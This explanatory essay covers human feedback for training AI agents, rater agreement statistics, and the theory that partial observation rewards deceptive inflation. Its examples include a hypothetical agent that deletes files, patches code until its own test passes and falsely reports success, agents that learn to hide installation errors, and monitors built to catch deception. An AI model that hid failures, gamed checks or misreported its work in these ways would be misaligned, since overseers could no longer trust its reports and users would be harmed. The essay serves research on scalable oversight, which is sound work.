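# Why human raters struggle to judge long agent trajectories

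## How human comparisons became a training reward, and what raters were shown

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it did, and adjusting it so that behaviour with a high score, or *reward*, becomes more likely. Unlike video games, most useful tasks have no built-in score. In 2017 a group at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could supply the reward by choosing the better of two short samples of behaviour. OpenAI then applied the method to language models, first for summaries and other short texts and later for a model that searched the web.

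Language models now also work in terminals, browsers and code editors, sometimes for hours, and most of their training on such tasks uses rewards that a program computes. This may be because people cannot judge hours of machine work well enough to reward it, or simply because programs are cheaper. Weighing these explanations requires knowing what raters saw and what they were asked, because "human judgement" can mean choosing between two video clips in a few seconds or spending a morning reading logs.

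### A three-hour task

Suppose a billing program overcharges customers who hold two discounts at once, and an engineer asks an agent to fix the bug. An *agent* is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as commands or clicks, and reading the results. This one lists the files, opens some of them, runs the existing tests, edits a function and runs the tests again. At step 70 it misreads a function and wrongly concludes that rounding causes the overcharge. At step 140 it deletes a folder of old invoices because warnings about the folder keep cluttering its output. Around step 310 one of its own tests fails, and it patches the code until that test passes. After three hours and some 400 steps, it reports in a tidy closing message that the bug is fixed, but the program still overcharges those customers.

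The *trajectory* is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations in this one attempt. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $\tau = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T)$, where each $a$ is an action, each $o$ is the resulting observation, and $T$ is the number of steps, here 400. Research runs are often shorter. The coding runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) averaged 61 steps under a cap of 100. While the agent acts, its surroundings (the *environment*) pass through a series of states as files change and folders disappear. A change that was not part of the task, such as the loss of the invoices, is a *side effect*.

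People rarely see a trajectory in full. They see a *trace*, a record that someone has prepared for them and that may leave things out. It might consist of the closing message and the changed lines of code, every command with the long outputs cut off, or a screen recording. A *rater* is a person paid to judge a model's work for training or evaluation. Even a careful rater who receives only the closing message and the edited function cannot find out about the invoices.

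The attempt now needs a reward. The engineer could run the agent twice and have a rater choose the better attempt, which is a *human comparison*. Or the engineer could write a test in advance that creates a customer with two discounts, charges the customer and checks the total. A program runs the test at noon and returns 1 or 0, in this case 0. That number is an *environment-verified reward*. Liu and colleagues list its usual forms as an executable test, a check of an answer, or a condition on the environment's state. They call reinforcement learning on such rewards the dominant recipe for training agents, though people still have to write the tasks and the checks. The test takes about as long to run after 400 steps as after four. But it checks only what its author thought of, so an agent that repaired the discount and also deleted the invoices would score 1.

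### From pairs of clips to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) studied tasks where a person can recognise good performance but cannot easily define it with a formula. Their learners were simulated robots and players of Atari games, not language models. People could not feasibly score everything a learner did, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers therefore had people judge a small sample and trained a second neural network, now called a *reward model*, to predict those judgements.

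The learner starts by acting more or less at random, and software cuts short clips from its trajectories. A rater watches two clips and marks one as better, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", which removes the pair from the data. For each moment of a clip, the reward model takes in what happened and outputs a number, $\hat{r}$. Training fits these numbers to the raters' choices as closely as possible. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then pushes the learner towards behaviour with high predicted reward. Raters compare clips of the new behaviour, and the process repeats.

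What connects the numbers to the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the results of paired contests into scores. For two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers $\sigma^1$ is

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

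where each sum adds up the predicted reward over the moments of one clip. Only the difference between the two totals matters. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. If the left clip leads by 1 it is about 73%, and if it leads by 4, about 98%. Chess ratings work in the same way, with a gap in points standing for a chance of winning. During training the reward model pays a penalty of $-\log \hat{P}$ for the choice the rater actually made. Where it had given the left clip 73%, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose left and 1.31 if the rater chose right, so choices that it thought unlikely move it the most.

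Christiano and colleagues corrected for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. They reasoned that people still make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. This assumption caps the predicted probability that a rater will prefer a given clip at 95%. They also trained several reward models at once and sent raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Choosing pairs this way helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

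Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and raters took three to five seconds on average to answer. The learners received feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment, and the experiments with real raters needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. On the simulated robot tasks, learners given 700 comparisons performed close to those that had the true reward. The Atari games were harder. Learners trained on human answers there mostly did as well as or slightly worse than learners trained on the same number of error-free answers computed from the true score. They often did about as well as learners trained on 40% fewer error-free answers. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper, this took less than an hour of a person's time while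 the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories, but Christiano and colleagues used clips because they yielded more information per minute of a rater's time. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, using less than ten times as much human time. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, rating time rose in proportion to clip length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which this was true. They did not test whether people judge whole trajectories badly.

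The efficiency depends on the task, though. In these games and robot exercises, most of what matters happens in view within a second or two, such as the ship getting hit or the robot moving to the right. The written instructions told raters to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and told those who judged Atari games not to worry about how the player had got into its situation. The formula rests on the same assumption, since it adds up the worth of each moment to get the worth of a stretch of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues noted that a reward could depend on the whole sequence instead. A short clip from around step 70 of the billing task would show an agent opening a file and drawing a conclusion, and nothing in it would look bad. The step was harmful because of the 330 or so steps that followed it, which a rater who sees only the clip cannot take into account.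 Even in one of the Atari games, Q*bert, the learner never got past the first level with human comparisons, and the researchers thought this might be because short clips of that game are confusing.

Video also did not show raters everything that mattered. The standard robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. A person watching a video cannot see torque, so the researchers removed the penalty. OpenAI's post describes another experiment, in which a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to raters to be grasping it.

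### From clips to finished texts

When OpenAI applied the method to language models, raters began to judge finished pieces of text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters made the same choice as the researchers 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% of the time on a task about summarising Reddit posts. Raters picked from several candidates, so these figures are not directly comparable with figures for pairs, but they were low enough to worry the people who took up the work next. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, attributed the earlier trouble to a mismatch between the quality researchers had in mind and what raters were evaluating. They wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback.

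After that, raters agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs of summaries, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Much of the remaining disagreement therefore probably came from the summaries themselves and from differences over what makes a good one, more than from careless work by the raters. Agreement also depends on how similar the two summaries are. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that researchers in the same project agreed on about 65% of pairs when both summaries came from one trained model, and on about 80% when one was a reference summary written by a person. Guessing would give 50%. An agreement rate therefore means little unless one knows how different the two items were.

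Stiennon and colleagues gave the model only one reward, for the whole summary. This loses little information when summaries are shorter than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With 400 steps of debugging, one reward has to cover everything from the first file listing to the closing message. A test that returns 1 or 0 has the same limitation, so this difficulty is not by itself a reason to prefer automated scoring to human raters.

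Some texts were too long for raters to judge whole. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) wanted summaries of entire novels, but having raters read each novel first would have made each data point more than 50 times as expensive. Instead, they split each book into sections and had a model summarise the sections, then summarise those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, raters compared the model's outputs against the text being summarised, without having read the book. The resulting summaries were sensible, and about 5% matched human ones in quality, but they often left out important details.

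Wu and colleagues' method relied on the fact that software can split books mechanically into pieces that each pose the same kind of task. They left open how far other tasks can be split this way. A debugging session seems poorly suited to it, because whether a conclusion at step 70 was reasonable depends on code the agent opened much earlier and on whether it went on to check the conclusion.

### WebGPT and the ten-minute comparison

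In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied human comparisons to a system that already fits the definition of an agent. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, look for a phrase on a page, or quote a passage as a reference. After at most 100 such actions, it had to write its answer. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things.

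The team collected 21,548 comparisons from 56 contractors, most of whom had a university degree. An average comparison took about ten minutes, 120 to 200 times as long as Christiano and colleagues' raters spent on a pair of clips. (Experts who compare professional work for GDPval, a later OpenAI benchmark, need about an hour.) A rater read the question and the first answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked how well the references supported each claim. The rater then repeated these steps for the second answer and gave a series of ratings, ending with an overall preference. Many of the intermediate steps were usually optional. Training used only the overall preference, reduced to better, worse or equal.

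Raters saw a question, two answers and the passages that the model had chosen to quote. Their comparison did not take into account the searches that led nowhere, the pages that the model opened and left, or the passages that contradicted the answer. In the terms of the billing example, the trace was the end product plus evidence that the agent itself had selected.

Raters saw the references because they could not otherwise have judged whether an answer was true. The questions covered a wide range of topics, and checking a claim from scratch takes slow research that often needs expertise and can lead two careful people to different conclusions. With the passages, raters only had to decide whether a given passage supported a given claim. Nakano and colleagues expected this to make the feedback more accurate and less noisy, because it is much easier to write an unambiguous procedure for checking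 support than for checking truth in general. They did not ask raters to do their own research. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge.

The WebGPT researchers pointed out that rewarding a model for persuasive references gives it an incentive to cherry-pick them. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept a question's assumptions and find sources that fitted them. They also found that raters struggled to spot subtle hallucinations, meaning false statements that look plausible, so the researchers did not directly test how often the model produced them.

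The model's browsing was still trained, but only indirectly. In the reinforcement learning runs, the reward model scored the final answer with its references, and that score was the reward for the whole episode. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained only to imitate human browsing 58% of the time. Letting the imitation model try 64 times and keeping the attempt the reward model scored highest did better, at 68%, and the team presented this version as its best. In both cases, the raters' comparisons of answers determined which browsing was reinforced or kept.

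Leaving the browsing out of what raters saw was fairly safe for WebGPT. The model could only send queries to a search engine and follow existing links, so a bad search might produce a bad answer but could hardly damage anything. An agent with a terminal can do damage that its final output doesn't show. In the billing task, a rater who compares two attempts by their closing messages and edited functions, the counterparts of WebGPT's answers and references, may well prefer the one that deleted the invoices.

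Raters agreed with each other on 73% of WebGPT comparisons and with the researchers on 74%, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. Stiennon and colleagues got similar rates for summaries of a few dozen words. Ten minutes of structured work on a prepared trace seems to have kept agreement close to its level for much shorter texts. However, the questions and pairs were different, and nobody ran the two tasks side by side.

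### Three different questions

A rater can be asked which attempt by an agent is better, whether an attempt succeeded (an *outcome judgement*), or, if it failed, at which step it went wrong (*error localisation*). People often discuss rater reliability as if a single number could cover all of these judgements.

Even on the billing task, asking which attempt is better gives different information from asking whether each one succeeded. If a second attempt also failed to fix the overcharge but left the invoices alone, a rater with a full trace could easily choose the better attempt. The same rater should judge both to be failures, so a reward based on those judgments would not distinguish the two attempts. Neither the comparison nor the success judgments provide any information about step 70.

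Raters can judge an outcome from little of the trajectory if they can see the final state and the task is clear. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students watched videos of phone-using agents, with screenshots, actions and the agents' written reasoning available, and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time. Agreement is much lower when annotators have to locate an error. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), for instance, they named exactly the same step in 40.3% of pairs. The two rates are not directly comparable, because two people guessing between success and failure will agree about half the time, while two people each picking one step out of several hundred will almost never agree by chance.

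Error localisation also has an ambiguity that the other questions lack, because a rater told to find "the mistake" could justify choosing either the cause of a failure or a symptom. Shen and colleagues distinguish the *cause*, the step that made the task fail, from the *symptom*, the step where the failure becomes visible. In the billing task, the misreading at step 70 is the cause, and the failing test around step 310 is a symptom.

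### Agreement, accuracy and kappa

Most studies of raters report *agreement*, which is how often raters give the same verdict. A training reward requires *accuracy*, which is how often the verdict matches an independently established truth. Researchers report agreement because it is far easier to measure. It requires a second rater, whereas accuracy requires a way to know the right answer without asking a rater. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), treat agreement as a precondition for validity but warn that it cannot guarantee validity, because two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

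When raters judge attempts as successes or failures, their rate of agreement sets only loose limits on their accuracy. If two raters agree on 90% of attempts, they are both right or both wrong on those, and exactly one of them is right on the other 10%. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 95%. It would be near 95% if they made mistakes independently, at the same rate, and were right more often than wrong. But seeing the same trace makes their mistakes less independent. If two raters see the closing message of the billing task, the edited function and the agent's own passing tests, both will probably report a success when the agent has failed.

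Shen and colleagues compared agreement between annotators with an outside measurement. They took failed coding runs, restarted the agent many times from just before and just after a step that an annotator had labelled as the mistake, and counted how often it went on to succeed. If the step caused the failure, the success rate should be lower after it than before it. A human annotator and a language model following the same annotation procedure gave the same answer on 15 of 30 failed runs, more often than either matched any of the four model judges in the main study. Yet the success rate did not drop at 5 of the 10 human labels tested. The test covered only one human annotator and a few steps, and a labelled step could still be a real mistake that this agent usually recovers from. Even so, it is a direct example of labels that a second annotator often reproduced but that often failed to mark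 the step that caused the failure.

Raw agreement has a further weakness, which is that some of it comes from luck. Cohen's *kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random but in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

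Suppose two raters judge the same 100 attempts at a hard task. Each marks 90 as failures and 10 as successes, and they agree on 90 of the 100. By chance, both would say "failure" on $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of attempts and "success" on $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or 0.44. The raters agree on 85 failures and only 5 successes, and disagree on the other 10 attempts. They therefore agree on only a third of the 15 attempts that at least one of them passed. If the verdicts serve as a reward, those 15 matter most because they decide which behaviour gets reinforced. If each rater had passed half the attempts, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

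The effect grows as the split becomes more lopsided. Artstein and Poesio give a case in which 95% of items belong to one category. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so raters who agree on 90% of items do slightly worse than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement changes how real figures compare. The phone-agent verdicts split almost evenly between success and failure, so 88.4% agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.77. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged whether agents that operate a computer had fully completed their tasks. They agreed on 98.6% of one agent's trajectories and 97.7% of another's, but kappa was 0.86 for the first agent and 0.88 for the second. These high kappas show that outcome judgements can be very consistent, even after the correction, when raters have a list of criteria and the full record.

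Kappa is hard to interpret when the behavior being judged is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares model judges with human annotators on whether coding agents overstepped their limits. For improper reading of files, Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with the annotators. For damage to the system's configuration, which hardly ever occurred in some of the tasks, kappa was −0.01 even though raw agreement was high. With so few positive cases, a few disagreements can bring kappa close to zero. Side effects are often this rare, so neither high raw agreement nor a low kappa is enough to show whether people notice them.

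The kind of mistake behind the disagreement also matters. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta simulated annotators whose errors they controlled and trained a neural network on the resulting labels. When the errors were random, they had little effect on what the network learned, and its accuracy was higher against the true labels than against the annotators' labels. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured performance was higher than its real performance. This could happen even with a kappa above 0.8 if the network had little other information to learn from.

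They studied a simple classifier with five labels, but a reward model is similar because it also learns to predict what people chose. The 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for is harmless because more comparisons will average it out. The robot hand in front of the camera causes a different kind of error. Every rater with that view would tend to make the same mistake, and more comparisons from the same view would only reinforce that mistake in the reward model. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

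## What theory predicts when a rater sees only part of the work

The robot hand in front of the camera appeared to raters to be grasping the object, so training rewarded that appearance. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out when training on human comparisons leads to this kind of result. The paper's model separates what happened, what the rater saw, what the rater believes happened, and how good the events were.

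Write $s$ for the true history of one attempt, meaning every state that the environment passed through. The rater sees only a trace, $O(s)$. Several histories can leave the same trace, so the rater holds a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, the probability that a particular history $s'$ lies behind it. The *return* $G(s)$ is what a history is really worth to the rater, with everything counted. Since the rater cannot see the history, they have to average over the possibilities, which gives the *observed return*:

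$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Raters in the model then choose between two traces by the Bradley–Terry formula, with these averages in place of the true returns.

The problem arises when the training software treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. The Bradley–Terry formula can be inverted to compute the difference in worth between two attempts from how often raters prefer one to the other. With enough comparisons, the reward model recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ exactly, apart from a constant that makes no difference. Reinforcement learning then searches for the *policy*, the agent's rule for choosing actions, with the highest average observed return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, but the rater wanted the one with the highest average true return, $J$. Two histories that leave the same trace get the same reward, however different they are, so training maximises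 how good the work looks. More comparisons do not help, because the reward model already predicts the raters perfectly. The same holds for direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

For any single history, the rater's mistake is an overestimate or an underestimate:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

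### A silent installation log

Suppose an agent has to install a piece of software, and the rater reads only the log. A successful installation prints nothing, while a failed one prints an error message unless the agent has added an instruction that discards error messages. The rater values a success at 5, a failure that shows in the log at 0, and a hidden failure at −1, because a hidden failure leaves the user relying on software that isn't there.

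A silent log can follow either a success or a hidden failure. A rater who gives success a 60% chance values the silent log at $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 2.6$. An error message is unambiguous and worth 0. So when an installation fails, hiding the error raises the agent's score from 0 to 2.6 but lowers the true value from 0 to −1.

This incentive disappears only when the rater is more than five-sixths sure that silence conceals a failure. If the rater gives success a probability $b$, the silent log is worth $5b - (1-b) = 6b - 1$, which is above 0 whenever $b$ is above 1/6. Less suspicion is needed when a hidden failure is worse. If it were worth −20 instead of −1, the incentive would disappear once $b$ fell below 80%.

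In the next case, half of all installations succeed, and the agent has a third setting, a long log that proves success when there is one. The rater dislikes reading it, so a success with the long log is worth only 4. With a 60% belief, the averages are as follows.

| Setting | True return $J$ | Observed return $J_{\text{obs}}$ | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
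| Normal log | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Hide errors | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Long log | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Training picks the second row, although the first is the best for the user.

The example simplifies one that Lang and colleagues analysed, in which an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, which needs them. In their version, a log that does not mention CUDA means that the agent either skipped the package or hid a failure. If the rater gives hiding an extra penalty of 1, hiding a failure benefits the agent until the rater's suspicion reaches five-sixths, as in our example. When the researchers trained simulated learners on a simulated rater's choices, the learners' behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted.

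They also found a case where the agent learns the wrong behavior however suspicious the rater is. When CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing, the agent should stop after the drivers. With a trusting rater, the agent learns to try anyway and hide the likely failure. Stopping quietly would look like concealment to a suspicious rater, so the agent then learns to attempt the installation openly, even though it will probably fail.

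### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

These two outcomes are examples of the failures that Lang and colleagues define. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimate and observed return are both higher than those of a reference policy. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimate and true return are both lower than those of the reference policy. An overjustifying agent gives up too much to prove that it did well, like a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

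The theorem requires the trace to be deterministic, meaning that the same history always leaves the same trace. It also requires that the trained policy, which has the highest observed return, is not truly optimal, and that the truly optimal policy does not have the highest observed return. Under these conditions, the trained policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly optimal one.

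The proof is short. For any history, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so $E^+ - E^- = G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging over everything a policy $\pi$ does gives

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must be larger too, so the average overestimate must be higher or the average underestimate lower. In the table, the difference between the two rises from −1.2 with the normal log to 0.6 with hidden errors, entirely because overestimates increase.

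Overjustification appears if the rater is more suspicious. At a 40% belief in success, the rater values the silent log at 1.4. Hiding errors then scores 1.4 on average, compared with 0.7 for the normal log and 2.0 for the long log, so training leads the agent to choose the long log and the user loses half a point of true value. If the agent can choose only among these three settings, hiding scores highest when the belief is above 50%, the long log scores highest when it is below, and the normal log never does.

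The theorem shows which way raters' errors must shift if training picks a worse policy, but not how often this happens or how much value is lost. The term "deceptive" does not imply intent. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the episode sometimes starts in a bad state through no fault of the agent, and training still favours actions that conceal the bad start.

### Which assumptions matter

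Real people do not compute expected returns and then choose according to a neat probability formula. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this and call their assumption optimistic, since they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. They also construct a case in which training never picks the best action, however raters choose. Two end states look identical, and the action that leads to the better one occasionally leads to a third state that looks different. If raters prefer the shared appearance, training picks the action that always produces it, which leads to the worse of the two states. If they prefer the third state, training leads to that state instead.

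The assumption that raters do not know the agent's policy matters more. If a rater knew the policy behind each log and reasoned perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ and the problem would disappear. In the installation example, the rater would know that silence always means success in the normal setting, but only half the time in the hiding setting. The averages would be 2.5 for the normal setting and 2.0 for the hiding setting, so the honest agent would score higher. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since a rater with that knowledge could give correct feedback without looking at the log.

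A rater who knows how often silent logs conceal failures can still reward agents for hiding errors. Suppose every agent hides its errors and the rater has learned, correctly, that half of all silent logs conceal a failure. The rater then scores a silent log at 2, which is right on average, but still scores an error message at 0, so an agent that began to report its failures would lose reward.

Lang and colleagues also make the rater's job easier than it is in practice by assuming that the trace depends only on what happened in the environment. They set aside cases where the agent itself tells the rater how things went, but in the billing task the agent's closing message is a large part of what the rater reads. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives a minimal model of such self-reporting, in which an agent receives a bonus for claiming success. If nobody verifies the claim, any bonus above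 zero makes "success" the agent's best report, whatever the outcome.

The state may also stay hidden in practice when the rater has the full record. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the model to raters who see everything but cannot assess it. They describe each history by *features*, such as whether a proof is correct, and allow the rater's beliefs about these features to be wrong even when the trace is complete. This describes a rater who has all 400 steps of the billing task on screen but does not realise at step 70 that the agent has misread the function.

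### Consequences that arrive after the verdict

Raters also can't see consequences that appear only after they have judged the work. Suppose the rater of the billing task does see the agent delete the old invoices at step 140. Whether the deletion causes serious harm may depend on whether an auditor asks for the invoices in March. A rater who scores the work before then has to predict the consequences, and the agent's own account of its work can influence that prediction.

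Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with chatbots that advise people on purchases. They distinguish two values that a rater could report:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim b}[U(x)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim w}[U(x)]$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world after the conversation, and $U(x)$ is how well things can be expected to turn out for the user from there. In the first value, $b$ is the person's belief about the world, which the chatbot has had a chance to shape. In the second, $w$ is the belief of a separate *world model*, which predicts outcomes and has not read the conversation. The world model may be wrong, but the chatbot cannot make it more wrong by talking, so it no longer gains anything by exaggerating. The method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A simulated user makes a decision, the world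 model generates what happens next, and the evaluator gives feedback only after that.

In the main experiments, a customer needed a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, and could learn about three products only by asking the chatbot, which saw the full specifications. The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the feature, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable one. A larger language model played the customer and simulated the outcomes. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true utility fell to −0.71. When it was trained with simulated hindsight instead, the rating was 0.41 and the utility 0.18. The utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes.

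Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of a chatbot trained either on immediate feedback or with hindsight. Immediately after their decision, people rated the two almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate-feedback chatbot and 3.69 for the hindsight chatbot. After buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the immediate-feedback chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight chatbot's was 3.71. True utility was −0.16 with the immediate-feedback chatbot and 0.43 with the hindsight chatbot, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers then chose to return the product, was 64% and 23% respectively. Ratings taken at the end of the conversation therefore did not show which chatbot was harmful and which was useful. However, the feedback used to train the chatbots came from a language model.

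Their theory also indicates how much hindsight a rater needs. If the rater sees $N$ further steps, the gap between the values of two attempts is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\underline{r}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 99 with no hindsight, about 36 after 100 steps and 0.65 after 500. The guarantee comes from discounting the future. If a loss in March matters as much as a loss today, $\gamma$ is close to 1 and the rater has to wait until March.

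Simulating consequences is faster than waiting for them, but the argument that simulated hindsight resists manipulation is weaker for agents than for advisers. A world model can ignore what a chatbot said and use only what the customer bought. To predict the consequences of deleting a folder, however, it has to take the agent's action as input, and training can then lead the agent to actions whose consequences the world model misjudges. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) shows this happening in a model trained to propose machine-learning experiments and rewarded using another model's predictions of the results. With a fixed predictor, the gap between predicted and real reward rose sharply after step 64, to about 2.0 at step 96, and one type of proposal grew from 30% to 79% of the total. With a predictor recalibrated on real runs, the gap stayed below 1 and that type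 of proposal fell to 8%. Simulated hindsight therefore seems to need regular recalibration against real outcomes.

*ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of recorded events, so software can score an agent's commitments against what actually happened without waiting for the outcomes. This suits predictions and alerts better than actions such as deleting files, because a recording cannot show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

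*MONA* (2025) instead relies on the overseer's forecast. The overseer scores each step by how useful it seems for the rest of the task, and training ignores what the step later leads to. The agent then gains nothing from a long plan whose purpose the overseer does not understand, even if the plan would produce a good-looking result. However, the overseer's misjudgements of single steps go directly into the reward. Scoring in hindsight corrects those misjudgements, but it also rewards any route to an outcome that looks good to the rater.

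### Remedies and what they require

One way to repair the reward is to correct for what the rater believed. If the training software is told that raters give a silent log a 60% chance of success, it can treat their score of 2.6 as an average over success and failure and try to estimate the value of each. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. The correction produced the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those three results to luck.

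Often the comparisons are not enough to determine the true values. In the installation example, they establish only that $0.6x + 0.4y = 2.6$, where $x$ is the value of success and $y$ the value of a hidden failure. The true values, 5 and −1, fit this equation, but so do 1 and 5, which would make a hidden failure better than a success. No further comparison of logs can rule out the second pair. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*, and they give a condition under which it disappears. When the condition holds, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred values. When ambiguity remains, a reward that fits every comparison can lead to an even worse policy than ordinary training does.

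Someone also has to know the rater's beliefs, and nobody can write down a person's probability for every possible history of a complex environment. Lang and Forré therefore replace histories with features and look for a model that can stand in for the rater's beliefs without matching them exactly. They prove that the ambiguity vanishes if the rater's beliefs across all the traces are varied enough to span the feature combinations that can occur. In practice, they suggest building the belief model from the internal representations of a large language model, but they call this proposal preliminary and did not test it.

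Looking at more of the work, at least some of the time, may be simpler. Suppose an inspector opens the full record behind a share $a$ of silent logs and gives each hidden failure found its true value of −1, while the rater's belief about the other logs stays at 60%. A hidden failure then scores $2.6(1-a) - a$ on average, which falls below 0 only if the inspector opens more than 72% of the logs. If the inspector opens only 10%, each hidden failure found must score below −23.4 to bring the average below 0, so rare inspections can work only with penalties far larger than the harm itself.

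*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) uses a second model, the monitor, as the inspector. The monitor reads the agent's whole trajectory and describes any deception it finds. A fixed verifier checks this charge against the trajectory and, if it holds up, rewards the monitor and penalises the agent. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that if the verifier is perfect and the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the evaluator's errors, the agent behaves honestly and the monitor reports correctly at every equilibrium. An imperfect verifier is good enough if its average score is always off by less than half the reward for a correct charge and the penalty meets a similar condition.

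In experiments with small language models, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 26% at reducing deception in role-play. It also beat them at completing tasks without deception, by 15% on search tasks and 40% on shopping tasks. The method still worked when the monitor was weaker than the agent. The proof relies on a verifier that can recognise a valid charge in the trajectory, so it does not cover harm that does not show in the trajectory or that the verifier consistently fails to understand.

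### Automatic checks with the same blind spot

The proof about overestimates and underestimates doesn't depend on a human. It uses only a true return and a reward that someone maximises in its place, so it also applies when the reward comes from a test that reads part of the final state. In a discussion under his forum post, also called *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang agreed that the problem would remain even if the value of each trace were known and nobody had to infer it from comparisons.

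The test in the billing task gives a correct fix a score of 1 whether or not the agent deletes the invoices. That doesn't itself reward deletion. But if clearing the invoice folder shortens the output and raises the chance of a correct fix from 50% to 55%, training will favour clearing it, because the lost invoices don't lower the score.

Unlike a rater, a program that reads the final state directly cannot be influenced by the wording of the closing message. But a person may notice the missing folder and mark the attempt down, while a fixed test will miss it every time.

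Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed training with a check that accepts all correct work and some incorrect work. The reward is the share of attempts that pass. Suppose that 40% of attempts are correct early in training and another 5% are wrong but pass, and that later 35% are correct and 30% are wrong but pass. The reward has risen from 0.45 to 0.65 while correctness has fallen. Moya and colleagues derive when this happens and show that it can be self-reinforcing, since the wrong answers that pass become a larger part of what training rewards. They also observed the pattern in a language model.

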